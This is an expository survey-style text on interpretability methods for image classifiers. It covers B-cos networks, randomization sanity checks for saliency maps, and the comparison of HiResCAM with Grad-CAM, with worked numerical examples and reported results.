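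The argument from bounded outputs also applies less directly to newer B-cos networks, which contain normalisation layers that rescale the values passing through them. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) note in *B-cosification* that if such a layer follows a B-cos layer, multiplying all the B-cos layer's weights by a constant changes nothing, so fixing their length at 1 no longer matters. The cosine factor still matters because it varies from input to input and rescaling can't cancel it.

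### Biases, normalisation and attention

The contribution map is complete only because B-cos networks have no biases. Böhle and colleagues measured how much biases could matter by leaving them in the normalisation layers of several networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the common BatchNorm and InstanceNorm layers, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest class scores. With LayerNorm they seemed unimportant, and with PositionNorm they even seemed to reduce that difference. In some networks, though not all, a map that omitted the biases could therefore miss what decided the prediction.

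The 2022 networks had no normalisation layers, ReLU or max pooling. With B above 1, the B-cos transformation is already nonlinear, so the network doesn't need a separate activation function. The designers still found it useful to build each neuron from two B-cos units and pass on the larger output, an arrangement called MaxOut. For a given image, MaxOut only determines which of the two weight vectors applies, so W(x) can still summarise the network.

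The later paper restored normalisation, which makes deep networks easier to train. A normalisation layer subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor and adds a learned bias. The division is not linear, but for a given image it is multiplication by a number, which can become part of W(x). The researchers deleted the learned bias. Subtracting a mean computed from the current input can stay, because that mean is a weighted sum of the input. After training, however, BatchNorm usually subtracts a stored mean, which is a constant, so they removed this step as well.

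Attention needs even less adjustment. If X holds the tokens, an attention step computes A(X)VX, where V is a matrix of learned weights and A(X) contains the proportions in which the step mixes the tokens. For a given image, A(X)V is a fixed matrix, so the step is already dynamically linear. Böhle and colleagues got the best results by replacing only the final projection with a B-cos layer.

B-cos vision transformers keep one bias, the positional embedding, which is a vector added to each token to encode its location. Part of the class score comes from these embeddings, so the pixel contributions do not add up to the whole score. The researchers report that this did not harm interpretability in their experiments. It still matters when expressing a region's importance as a share of the score, because the contributions add up exactly only in the convolutional versions.

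### Extracting and drawing the map

A forward pass computes the class score, and a single backward pass computes the weights w_c(x) without constructing the large matrices. The backward pass must treat the cosine factors, and any normalisation and attention factors, as constants.

This condition changes the map. Unit A in the example produces 1.8, and its contribution map is (1.8, 0) because its weight on the second input is zero. An ordinary gradient also includes each input's effect on the cosine. That gradient is (0.984, −0.288), and multiplying it by the input gives about (2.95, −1.15). Both maps add up to 1.8, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either. The second input's score is negative in the gradient-based map because raising that input would turn the input vector away from the unit's weights.

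B-cos networks use an unusual colour encoding. With the standard values for red, green and blue, black pixels are zeros and can't contribute, so a network trained to produce large outputs would favour bright regions. Böhle and colleagues therefore represent each pixel by six numbers,

(r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b),

which always add up to 3, whether the pixel is bright or dark.

The extra channels also let the direction of a pixel's vector identify its colour. This is necessary because training encourages the weights to match the direction of the input but not its length. In the standard encoding, an almost black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) has the same direction as a pure red one (1, 0, 0). In the new encoding, these pixels become (0.001, 0, 0, 0.999, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which have different directions.

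The coloured explanations in the papers are drawings of these weights, made in three steps:

1. Keep only the pixels whose total contribution to the class is positive.
2. For each colour, rescale the weight on the channel and the weight on its complement so that they add up to 1. If the weights for r and 1 − r are 0.03 and 0.01, the red value in the drawing is 0.75.
3. Make a pixel more opaque the longer its weight vector is. The later paper divides by the 99.9th percentile of the lengths in the image, so that only the very strongest pixels are fully opaque.

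The drawing often looks like the object cut out of the photograph, although the procedure doesn't copy any of the original pixels. Unlike the contribution map, it hides all evidence against the class, and its opacity depends on the size of the weights rather than on how much each pixel contributed. The contribution map is therefore better for ranking regions.

### Accuracy and its cost

On CIFAR-10, Böhle and colleagues trained a simple network with nine convolutional layers and MaxOut for several values of B.

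| B | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 |

As B rose from 1.25 to 2.5, accuracy fell by 1.4 points, while the maps became better at locating the relevant part of a test image. A version with B = 2 and no MaxOut reached 91.5% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for a standard ResNet-56.

The first ImageNet results were also close to those of standard networks. The B-cos VGG-11 reached 69.6% accuracy, against 69.0% for the original, but the B-cos versions of DenseNet-121, ResNet-34 and InceptionNet scored 1.1, 1.6 and 1.9 points lower than the originals. Longer training brought the B-cos DenseNet-121 up to 74.4%, equal to the standard network, but MaxOut had doubled its size from 7.9 million parameters to 15.8 million. A B-cos DenseNet with 8 million parameters reached 73.2%, and one without MaxOut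 reached 72.6%, so the loss at equal size was between one and two points. Training and running a B-cos network also took up to 60% longer than training and running a standard network of the same size, though the researchers expected better software to reduce this.

The later networks, which add normalisation layers and drop most of the MaxOut units, were about as accurate as their standard counterparts. Under a standard training schedule of about 90 epochs (passes through the training images), Böhle and colleagues report accuracy losses from 0.2 points for ResNet-50 to 2.0 points for a ResNeXt. Training for 600 epochs raised the B-cos ResNet-152 to 80.2%, still 2.1 points below its standard counterpart. The newer ConvNeXt designs lost up to 5.0 points, which the researchers attribute to a training schedule that others had carefully tuned for the standard version.

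Small vision transformers lost the most accuracy. The smallest dropped 10.3 points to 60.0%, while the two largest lost less than one point. Adding four convolutional layers before the transformer narrowed the gap, and the largest models with these layers matched the standard ones.

Böhle and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of convolutional B-cos networks to the missing biases, since the gap disappeared when they trained the standard networks without biases too. That comparison may make the B-cos networks look better than they are, because some of the bias-free standard networks may have trained badly. Without biases, the standard ResNet-101's accuracy fell by about seven points, to roughly 70%, whereas Grabska-Barwińska's bias-free ResNet-50 lost almost nothing.

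### Converting a pretrained network

Training from scratch is expensive, and for very large models it can be out of reach. Arya and colleagues therefore developed B-cosification, which turns a pretrained network into a B-cos network and then fine-tunes it. They first rewrite the network in a form that computes exactly the same outputs:

- **Input.** The first layer must accept six colour channels instead of three. Standard networks subtract the average value from each channel and divide by its standard deviation. After this step, the complement of a colour has the same value with the opposite sign. Giving half of each original weight to the colour and minus half to its complement therefore leaves the result unchanged.
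- **Activations and weights.** ReLU stays, because it is a special case of MaxOut in which one of the two units has only zero weights. The weights keep their original lengths.

At this point the network is a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases, and its maps are as hard to read as before. The researchers then set B to 2, delete all the biases and fine-tune the network to recover its accuracy. They tried making these changes gradually, but making them all at once was simpler and worked about as well. Deleting the biases mattered more for the maps than for the predictions. A ResNet-18 that kept its biases had an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 71.5% without them, but only about half the localisation score.

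The table compares ImageNet accuracy for some of the networks that Arya and colleagues converted. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning epochs a converted network needed to match the B-cos network trained from scratch.

| Network | Standard (%) | B-cos from scratch (%) | B-cosified (%) | Epochs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 29 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 46 |
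| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 | 10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 | 18 |
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 10 |
| ViT-Base | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 57 |
| ViT-Large with convolutional layers | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 | not reached |

Averaged over all the architectures, conversion beat training from scratch by 2.5 points and reached the same accuracy 5.2 times as fast. It nearly eliminated the large loss in the smallest transformer. Converted networks were more accurate than the standard networks in five of twelve cases, but they had also had more training in total, which may explain some of the gain. The converted ResNet-50 with the newer weights quickly matched the B-cos version but ended 3.6 points below the network it came from, so conversion lost much of the benefit of the better starting weights.

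Conversion may also weaken one advantage of the colour encoding. Because the input is normalised, a pixel of exactly average colour becomes six zeros and can't contribute to the class score, just as a black pixel can't in the standard encoding.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable vectors (embeddings) and can classify a picture by finding the description closest to it. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 version to match the original's image embeddings, using either ImageNet or a collection of captioned images called CC3M. On classification tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for, the converted model was somewhat less accurate than the original CLIP, but came closer to it than a rival method that attaches a linear layer to an existing B-cos network.

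Its maps show which pixels contributed to the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "A photo of a cow." The plain maps were widely scattered. Giving extra weight to the parts of the last layer most similar to the phrase produced much more focused maps. These are useful for finding the cow, but they explain a reweighted embedding rather than the one the model uses to classify the image.

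### Diffusion models and graph networks

*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to Stable Diffusion, which generates an image from a text prompt by repeatedly removing noise. The adapted model gives each word or word fragment in the prompt a relevance score. In one failed attempt to generate a shark, the word "shark" scored only 0.18%. The summary is incomplete here because the network has several inputs, and each acts as a bias when the others are explained. For one sample, an image rebuilt from the summary was still close to the generated one after a correction for brightness. The model produced worse images than a standard model, and the researchers trained it only on 100,000 images of five kinds of object at 64 × 64 pixels.

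Graph networks process objects such as molecules, in which atoms are nodes and bonds are links. Each node repeatedly combines its own values with those of its neighbours. Groß and colleagues prove that the network remains dynamically linear if it combines these values by addition. The prediction is then exactly the sum of the nodes' contributions. One way to select the important part of a graph is to take the smallest set of nodes whose contributions exceed a chosen share of the total, just as a cumulative threshold selects image patches.

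The effect on accuracy varied. On two chemical data sets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms and misses) fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73. On handwritten digits represented as graphs, it rose from 0.86 to 0.93. An explanation took about a millisecond, compared with around 300 for a popular post-hoc method. In three tests where the relevant nodes were known in advance, the B-cos maps identified them best. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that these tests measure plausibility, and base their claim of faithfulness on the exact decomposition.

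### The case for a built-in map

The strongest argument for B-cos networks is that their maps are much less open to dispute. When a post-hoc method produces a strange map, the cause may be the network or the approximation. In *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Böhle (2024) studied a network that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. He found that a post-hoc map agreed with known signs of the disease, but notes that this agreement can't establish which patterns the network used. In a convolutional B-cos network, the contributions shown in the map add up to the class score and follow from the same weights that produced it.

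A contribution map also accounts for every layer of the network and gives every pixel a score. Böhle and colleagues object that Grad-CAM explains only the classification head, which is 1 of 121 layers in DenseNet-121, and that its maps are correspondingly coarse. A contribution map takes little compute because it needs only one backward pass.

Because the scores in each map add up to the class score, subtracting the maps for two classes fully explains why one class scores higher than the other. A rescaled heatmap can't be used this way. Böhle and colleagues subtracted the maps for ambiguous images and found evidence for the two classes in different parts of the image.

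The maps can also expose unwanted cues. In a B-cos DenseNet-121, the researchers noticed that some units responded to watermarks. Across the 500 images that activated one of these units most strongly, it consistently responded to text in or over the picture. Those images came from only a fraction of the thousand classes, so a watermark did help to predict the class. For some pictures of gondolas and golf carts, the weights also matched parts of the background.

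### The limits of an exact summary

A B-cos map requires training a new network or converting an existing one. After conversion, the map describes the converted network, which may rely on different cues for a given image even if its overall accuracy is the same as the original's. This limitation is serious for an auditor who has to explain a particular classifier already in use, but minor for a team that can choose its own architecture.

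A deeper limit is that W(x) is exact only for the image x. Changing the image changes the cosines, and therefore the weights. In the two-layer example, the first input contributed 2.41 of the output of 4.86, so setting that input to zero would leave 2.45 if the weights stayed fixed. The output actually falls to 1.64, a drop of 3.22, because the remaining input is less well aligned with the units. In unit A alone, the second input contributes zero, yet setting that input to zero raises the output from 1.8 to 3.

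The same problem arises with attention. The content of one patch can change how much attention the network gives another, but the contribution map is computed with the attention weights held fixed. A patch that mainly redirects attention may therefore get a low contribution score.

Groß and colleagues consider B-cos explanations faithful by construction. For networks with no remaining bias terms, this is true in the sense that the explanations account for the output. But the map doesn't necessarily show whether the prediction would stay the same without a certain region.

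## Does the map depend on what the network learned?

An untrained network gives every class a score, and Grad-CAM will produce a map for any of those scores. In a convolutional B-cos network, the contributions add up to the score whether or not the network has been trained. If the maps from an untrained and a trained network look the same, their pattern probably comes from the image or the architecture, and they can't show what training changed.

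Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this reasoning into two tests, one that randomizes a network's weights and one that randomizes its training labels. In each test, they measured how similar the original and altered networks' maps were for the same images.

### Randomizing weights and labels

In cascading randomization, the researchers replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then those of each earlier layer in turn, computing new maps at every step. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to show which layers a map depends on.

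"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applies the weight test to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights are randomized in 17 blocks. It also applies the test to two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

For the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels of the two small data sets and trained new networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can only do this by memorizing, so its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps evidently wouldn't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a 2023 survey, calls the label test extremely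 time-consuming because networks take a long time to fit shuffled labels and need specially chosen training settings.

Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in three ways:

- **Spearman rank correlation** compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. The researchers computed it both with the signs of the scores and with absolute values.
- **The structural similarity index (SSIM)** compares the averages, variation and shared patterns of two maps within small windows.
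- **The correlation of HOGs** (histograms of oriented gradients) compares the directions of the edges in two maps. These gradients are changes in brightness across the map, not gradients of the class score.

### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Their maps changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights and when they trained it on shuffled labels. Training on shuffled labels made the Grad-CAM maps more disconnected.

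Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight randomization test because their maps hardly changed, whichever layer the researchers randomized. Guided Backpropagation also produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays and for the same network with entirely random weights. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation's maps did change, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

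The results were mixed for input times gradient and for integrated gradients, a related method that averages gradients over a series of images between a blank one and the real one. Both kinds of map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights, and the rank correlation of their absolute scores with the original maps stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, which means that whether a pixel counted for or against the class had become arbitrary.

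### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some attribution maps. The closest matches were from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which also changed least in the tests. This makes judging maps by eye unreliable, because an object's edges look like good evidence to a viewer who already knows what the object is.

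Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to explain why edges can appear without training. It slides one 3 × 3 filter across a grey image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine surrounding ReLU units are active. In a uniform region all nine units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge some units are active and others aren't, so the gradients differ between pixels. The edge therefore shows up even if the filter is random. The researchers suggest only tentatively that the same principle applies to deep networks.

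### What this means for the human studies

The original human studies of Grad-CAM used Guided Grad-CAM, so its failure affects how to interpret their results. Workers identified the depicted object more often with these maps than with Guided Backpropagation alone, which is still evidence that Grad-CAM adds information about the class. But the maps' recognisable details come from Guided Backpropagation, and probably largely reflect the photograph's edges.

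A more serious problem with the trust study, in which workers rated VGG as more reliable than AlexNet, is that the two networks have different architectures. Adebayo and colleagues note that a map can depend on the architecture even if it doesn't depend on the weights. Workers may therefore have preferred VGG's maps because its layers produce cleaner edges, and might have preferred them even if neither network had been trained. Showing people maps from untrained copies of both networks would help settle this.

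### How the measure affects the verdict

Grad-CAM passed the weight test by visual inspection, but the SSIM between its maps before and after randomization stayed high. On Inception v3, its SSIM was among the highest, with Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Grad-CAM maps from ResNet-50 stayed relatively similar after randomization, and attributed this to their coarseness.

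The formula for SSIM shows why coarse maps can score highly. Apart from a factor that compares the averages, the score for one window of maps A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances inside the window, σ_AB is the covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are flat there, the variances and covariance are zero and the score is C/C = 1. If both contain unrelated noise, the covariance is near zero but the variances aren't. With C = 0.0009 and variances of 0.04, the score is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01.

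Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM over windows 5 pixels wide, and one cell of a Grad-CAM map covers a much wider block. Most windows therefore fall on a nearly flat part of the map, both before and after randomization. They checked their measures by comparing pixel-level maps with random noise, and got values very close to zero. That check doesn't show what score two unrelated smooth maps would get, which readers need to know to interpret Grad-CAM's SSIM.

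Rank correlation can give a different impression. *LightX3ECG* (2022) applied a variant of Grad-CAM to heart recordings and randomized only the network's final layer. The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization averaged 0.10 on one data set and 0.11 on another. Heart recordings are not images, so these results are only loosely comparable with those for Inception v3.

Noise causes the opposite problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that, for two maps with fixed averages and no negative covariance, expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. A map of pure noise therefore gets an excellent result, although it contains no information about the network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so plain gradients may get their good result partly because they are noisy.

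### How the task affects the verdict

The digit is the only object in an MNIST image. A correct map for a trained network highlights it, but a correct map for an untrained network that responds to any visible stroke might highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this similarity between the maps is not evidence for or against the attribution method, and that centred ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem.

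They designed tasks in which they knew which part of the image mattered:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. On an intact digit, its Guided Backpropagation map differed clearly from an untrained network's map.
- **Digits with added shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had learned to classify.
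- **Pairs of photographs.** They placed two ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and used only one of them to determine the label. After training on this task, a ResNet-18 produced maps with positive scores only on the relevant picture. An untrained copy and a copy with ordinary ImageNet training gave positive scores to both.

Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and didn't test Grad-CAM. Their results show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, so the broad claim that it is independent of the network is wrong. But for an ordinary photograph with one central object, the trained and untrained networks may still produce the same map, so someone using the method on such photographs should repeat the test on them.

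### What randomization leaves unchanged

Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between weight randomization and a second kind of test, in which they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image one after another and measured how much the prediction weakened. They used a thousand ImageNet images and three networks. Guided Backpropagation, which did badly under weight randomization, clearly beat plain gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients on the second test. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards and divides it among the inputs of each unit. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in defending it, but not in defending Guided Backpropagation.

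Part of their explanation is that cascading randomization starts at the output and leaves the earlier layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group of the same size, and both feed a unit with random weights. By their theorem, the probability that the small activations outweigh a positive contribution from the large ones is at most about 3%.

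Grad-CAM illustrates both points. When only the layers above the last feature maps are randomized, the feature maps stay the same and only the channel weights change. In the earlier two-channel example, weights of 1 and −1 gave the map [[4, 0], [1, 2]]. If randomization changed them to 1 and 0.2, the map would be [[4, 0.6], [2.2, 2]], which still peaks in the top left cell. If it changed them to −1 and 1, the map would be [[0, 3], [0, 0]]. We should therefore expect some similarity between the maps before and after randomization, even from a method that depends entirely on the network's weights.

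Skip connections carry values past a layer unchanged, so randomizing that layer may have little effect on a network's output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should hardly change in that case, and a method whose map changed a lot should be rated lower.

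They conclude that similarity after randomization can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but can't be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and it means that Grad-CAM's low rank correlation in one experiment isn't evidence that it is better than a method with a higher correlation. They acknowledge that blurring is also an imperfect standard, since it produces partly unnatural images.

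### Later versions and object detectors

Researchers can also randomize the layers from the input upwards. Binder and colleagues expect this order to give different results because it removes the strong activations that otherwise persist. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it among the established versions of the test and describes a 2024 revision by Hedström and colleagues that averages the results over noisy copies of each image to make them more stable. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) extends the weight and label randomization tests to methods that estimate how uncertain each map is. That uncertainty should rise when the weights or labels are random.

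In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. They tested Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients and smoothed versions of both, but not Grad-CAM. For the weight test, they scored maps for 15 images by eye on six criteria, giving higher scores to maps that were more sensitive to the weights.

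| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The smoothed versions got the same scores as the originals. The detector evidently mattered at least as much as the method. One reason is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units for Guided Backpropagation to modify, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. In Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern that kept SSIM high. Padmanabhan and colleagues write in the text that every method passed, but in the captions that Faster R-CNN failed. There is no agreed cut-off for passing, so the same maps can support either conclusion.

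### What the tests could show for B-cos maps

There seems to be no published test of B-cos maps under weight or label randomization, though Böhle and colleagues measured how well the maps locate the relevant part of an image. The closest test is in *Optimising for Interpretability* (2021), which introduces a related design whose contribution maps also come from the network's own weights. Resetting its layers from the output towards the input disturbed the maps at every step. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for a transformer with built-in patch maps. The similarity between its maps before and after randomization was low, though higher by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation.

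A B-cos map must depend at least partly on the weights. In a convolutional B-cos network, the contributions must add up to the class score, so the map must change when the score does. But its visible pattern could remain similar when the weights change, because the map multiplies the weights by the input. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers in place of gradients, the image's structure dominated the result, especially where the background was zero. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) likewise shows a handwritten 3 that remains visible in an input-times-gradient map when it shouldn't.

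The six-channel colour encoding should reduce this effect. If the weights were random and unrelated to the image, the typical size of a pixel's contribution would be proportional to the length of the pixel's vector. That length ranges from 0 for black to 1.73 for white with ordinary colours, but only from 1.22 for mid-grey to 1.73 for black or white with the B-cos encoding. Multiplication by the input therefore can't make one pixel's contribution much larger than another's. The encoding helps less in converted B-cos networks, because normalisation turns a pixel of average colour into six zeros.

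Edges could still enter through the weights, which depend on the image. The coloured drawings need a separate test. They include only pixels with positive contributions, and a contribution is positive only if the weights point at least partly in the direction of the pixel's colour. Even an untrained network might therefore produce a drawing that looks somewhat like the photograph.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes a different check for built-in explanations, in which researchers randomize the explanation and see whether the output changes. A B-cos network would pass almost automatically, because its output is the product of the input and the weights used as its explanation. Randomizing the trained weights and comparing how the map ranks pixels before and after would be more informative.

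### Recent tests of Grad-CAM

Two papers from 2026 applied cascading randomization to Grad-CAM maps from small networks. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) tested a plant disease classifier, and *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) tested a hand sign classifier. In both, randomizing the final layers and the last group of convolutional layers turned focused maps into nearly uniform ones, without the outlines that an edge detector would produce. The papers share two authors and use similar networks, so they don't provide independent confirmation. Both rely on example images and don't report a similarity score.

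A map can change with the network's weights, and so pass the test, but still mark the wrong places. The plant network's Grad-CAM maps depended on the trained weights, but deleting the highest-scoring pixels weakened the prediction more slowly than deleting pixels at random. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to leaves that fill most of the picture, with evidence spread across them. Passing is still necessary when the task gives trained and untrained networks different things to highlight, because a map has to depend on the weights to explain what a network learned.

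## Does the map mark the places the network used?

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole image. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, argue that Grad-CAM therefore sometimes highlights locations the network did not use. They propose HiResCAM, which makes a small change to the formula, and prove that it is exact for one kind of network.

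### What averaging removes

Because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, a channel's part of the map has the same pattern as its feature map, or the reverse if the weight is negative. Within that part, a cell twice as active as another gets twice the value. The gradients at individual cells may show that the less active cell counted more, or that one of the two lowered the score, but averaging removes these differences.

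HiResCAM (short for high-resolution class activation mapping) skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds the products over the channels:

H(i, j) = Σₖ Gₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j).

HiResCAM is input times gradient, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. Despite its name, it produces a map with the same coarse grid as Grad-CAM's.

The two-channel example from the account of Grad-CAM shows how much the averaging can change. Suppose its feature maps feed a single fully connected layer, so the gradients are that layer's weights.

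| Cell | First channel | Second channel | True contribution | Grad-CAM before ReLU | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 × 4 = 4 | −1 × 0 = 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 3 × 2 = 6 | −2 × 1 = −2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | −1 × 2 = −2 | −2 × 0 = 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

The true contributions are [[4, 3], [4, −2]], which add up to 9, the class score without its bias. Grad-CAM gets only the top left value right. It gives zero to the top right cell, which added 3 to the score, and 2 to the bottom right cell, which subtracted 2. It also ranks the bottom right above the bottom left, although no cell contributed more than the bottom left.

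### When HiResCAM is exact

The proof is short. If the last feature maps feed one fully connected layer, that layer has a separate weight for every cell of every channel, and the class score is

y = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j) + b.

The gradient of y with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is wₖ(i, j), so HiResCAM's products are the numbers that the layer adds to b to get the score y. Grad-CAM replaces each weight with the average over its channel, an average that the network never uses.

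Draelos and Carin describe this as a guarantee about locations in the image, but the proof covers only the final layer. A cell also depends on pixels outside its block, so a cell over the sky may be active because of a bird beside it. HiResCAM will correctly show that the cell raised the score, but the heatmap will highlight the sky.

Grad-CAM, CAM and HiResCAM all produce the same map in networks that end with global average pooling and one fully connected layer. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples, so their criticism doesn't apply to Grad-CAM at the last layer of many common classifiers. It applies fully to networks with one fully connected layer and no pooling. In networks with several fully connected layers, such as the original VGG, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to mark the places the network used.

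The HiResCAM paper recommends CAM for networks that end in global average pooling and one fully connected layer, and HiResCAM for any network with a single fully connected layer after its convolutions. The main argument for Grad-CAM is that it works on any convolutional network without retraining. That argument is weakened because Grad-CAM's map is provably exact only where CAM would give the same map.

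### How far the two maps differ in practice

To compare the methods on real photographs, Draelos and Carin had to build networks for which the methods produce different maps. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without pooling, then trained them further on 7,087 images from the 20-class PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset. They tested the networks on 1,449 other images with object outlines.

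The researchers first measured the distance between each map and the locations the network had used. For HiResCAM the distance was zero for every class. For Grad-CAM it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both in the ResNet. But they used the proof to identify the locations the network had used, so they were comparing HiResCAM with itself. The experiment shows that the two maps differ on real images, and the case for preferring HiResCAM depends on the proof.

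The second comparison used intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object's outline divided by the total area they cover together. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best result for each combination of method, class and network.

| Network | Grad-CAM, mean IoU (%) | HiResCAM, mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4 | 28.9 |
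| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8 | 29.1 |

Grad-CAM did slightly better, though not for every class. It was 8 points ahead on sofas in the ResNet but 6 points behind on birds in the DenseNet.

Draelos and Carin also showed 42 Mechanical Turk workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class, without telling them which method had made which map. Workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map rounder in all 20 classes, bigger in 16 and more focused on the object in 18. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM map bigger and 14% the HiResCAM map. Potted plants were the clearest exception, with 22% for Grad-CAM and 68% for HiResCAM. In one photograph of a potted plant, Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the picture.

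The less accurate map scores higher on these measures. Draelos and Carin conclude that researchers should never use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct, because a correct map of a network that recognises trains by their tracks will overlap poorly with the train. If the map has already been proved correct, however, a low IoU is evidence about what the network used. They therefore infer from HiResCAM's modest scores that both networks were using some background.

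They go further and say that only a proof can establish faithfulness. That seems too strong, because an experimenter can also test it by setting up the image or the network so that part of the right answer is known in advance.

### Grids of photographs

The grid pointing game tests a map on an image made by pasting together several photographs of different classes. A map for the class "espresso" should put its positive scores inside the espresso photograph. The localisation score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the correct photograph. In a 2 × 2 grid, a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. Background inside the correct photograph also counts as correct, so unlike a comparison with object outlines, the game doesn't assume that the network relied on the object itself.

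Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used 2 × 2 grids to test eleven post-hoc methods on VGG11 and ResNet-18. They chose only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They also note that when a grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one can raise the network's score for the other, because the network pools evidence from the whole grid. A map that highlights both dogs may then be correct but still score lower in the game.

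In a stricter setting called DiFull, the researchers cut the connections between the photographs. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and gets its own classification head, the part of the network that turns feature maps into class scores. Nothing outside a photograph can affect its score, so any attribution outside it must be wrong. The researchers also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

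Grad-CAM did worse here than in the ordinary game because it highlighted both copies. A channel that responds equally to both might have the feature map [[4, 0], [0, 4]]. If only the top left photograph affects the score, the gradients might be [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by the average gradient, 0.25, and produces [[1, 0], [0, 1]], which puts half the attribution on a photograph that can't affect the score. HiResCAM multiplies the feature map by the gradients cell by cell and produces [[4, 0], [0, 0]].

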